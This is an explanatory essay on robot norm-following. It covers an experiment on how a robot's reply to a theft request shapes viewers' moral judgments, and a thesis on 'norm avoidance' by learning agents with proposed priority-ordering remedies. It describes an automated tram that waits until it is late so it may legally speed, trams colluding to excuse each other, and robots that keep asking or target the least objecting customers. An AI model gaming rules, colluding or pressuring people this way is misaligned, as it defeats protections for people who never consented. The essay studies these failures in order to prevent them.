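In the test, 80 people watched a man ask a robot to steal "the cash box". Only the robot's reply varied. It either asked which of two boxes he meant or refused to steal either. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit the predicted difference than no difference, was 18.7 for this result. For what people thought the robot would consider permissible, it was above 12,000, so the evidence that the reply affected people's view of the robot was stronger than the evidence that it affected their own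 moral judgments.

Viewers gave no ratings beforehand, so the clarifying question may have weakened the norm or the robot's refusal may have strengthened it. The video with the question also stopped before the robot could refuse the clarified order. Both experiments measured viewers' opinions of a video, not whether they became more willing to steal or damage something.

Questions themselves don't seem to be the problem. In the board-game experiment, viewers judged the request no differently after the robot's mild question about the wallet than after its rebuke. That question drew attention to the norm, whereas "the left one or the right one?" implied that the norm didn't matter.

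### Norm avoidance

A learning agent can also earn more reward by bringing about the conditions under which a norm lapses. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and illustrates it with an automated tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram is rewarded for carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds. It would have arrived on time within the limit if it had left on time.

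The tram never breaks a rule that is in force. Lexicographic selection therefore can't prevent the trick, because leaving on time and leaving late both involve zero violations and the agent picks whichever earns more.

In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm. An agent avoids a norm if it acts against the norm after its defeat and has neither of two excuses:

1. Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no route to the goal complies with it.
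2. The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

The printed definition requires both excuses, but in the thesis's own examples either one is enough. For instance, a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road has just the first excuse, and Alcaraz still counts its behaviour as correct.

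The remedies give the agent more to learn than reward and violations. It also estimates how likely each action is to lead to a norm's defeat, and it counts as responsible if another available action would have made defeat less likely. Alcaraz proposes three orders of priority:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then acts against norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.
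- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward. The agent tries to reach as many goals as possible, then to comply even with norms that something else defeated.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but doesn't blame the agent for defeating a norm on a compliant route to a goal.

The table shows which methods chose the desired behaviour in six small test cases.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
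|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked road, longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Using too little shared energy would allow the agent to buy more and store it | Use the normal amount | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving shared energy to neighbours has the same effect | Give, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
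| Tram could wait, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tram at a busy stop, where serving more people is a separate goal | Wait, then keep to the limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex-O got all six cases right, but Alcaraz built them from the same distinctions as the remedies, so they show only that the methods work as designed in tiny worlds where the result of every action is certain. The fourth case is also debatable, and Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks the agent should give energy away without benefiting from it.

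Waiting for more passengers is wrong in the first tram case and right in the second, because the designer listed serving them as a goal only in the second. An operator who wanted the extra fares could make the delay acceptable by adding that goal to the list.

Agents could also help each other evade norms. If one tram blocked another until it was late, the second could speed because it wasn't responsible for the delay, and later do the same for the first. Alcaraz leaves this problem open.

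### Asking for an exception

Bringing about an exception on purpose is not always wrong. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go out for walks. Alcaraz argues that people have a right to do this, but that artificial agents have no such rights and should do what is ideal, not just what is permissible.

Asking permission is a harder case for the definition. Suppose the parcel robot asks the five people in the line whether it may go first, and they all agree. It has defeated the queueing norm by its own action and then acts against it, although it could have collected the parcel by waiting. The definition therefore classes this as avoidance, and Lex would make the robot wait, even though a customer who did the same would have done nothing wrong.

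This case differs from the tram's because the people the exception disadvantages, those in the line, agreed to it. A speed limit protects pedestrians and other road users, who had not agreed to the tram's exception. A designer could include agreement in the norm by wording it as "do not go ahead of anyone who has not agreed". The robot that asks would then be complying with the norm rather than defeating it.

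A delivery robot that asks to skip a queue needs permission from everyone it would delay. If only the person at the front of a five-person queue agrees, the robot still delays the other four without their permission. It could instead swap places with the person who agreed, which would delay nobody else. The people also need true information, so a robot that called every parcel urgent would not have real permission.

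People must also be free to refuse a robot's requests. A robot that learned from reward alone might learn to keep asking until somebody gives in, or to pick out the customers least likely to object. If it had to treat the first refusal as final for that errand, it would gain nothing by asking again, but it could still gain by choosing whom to ask.
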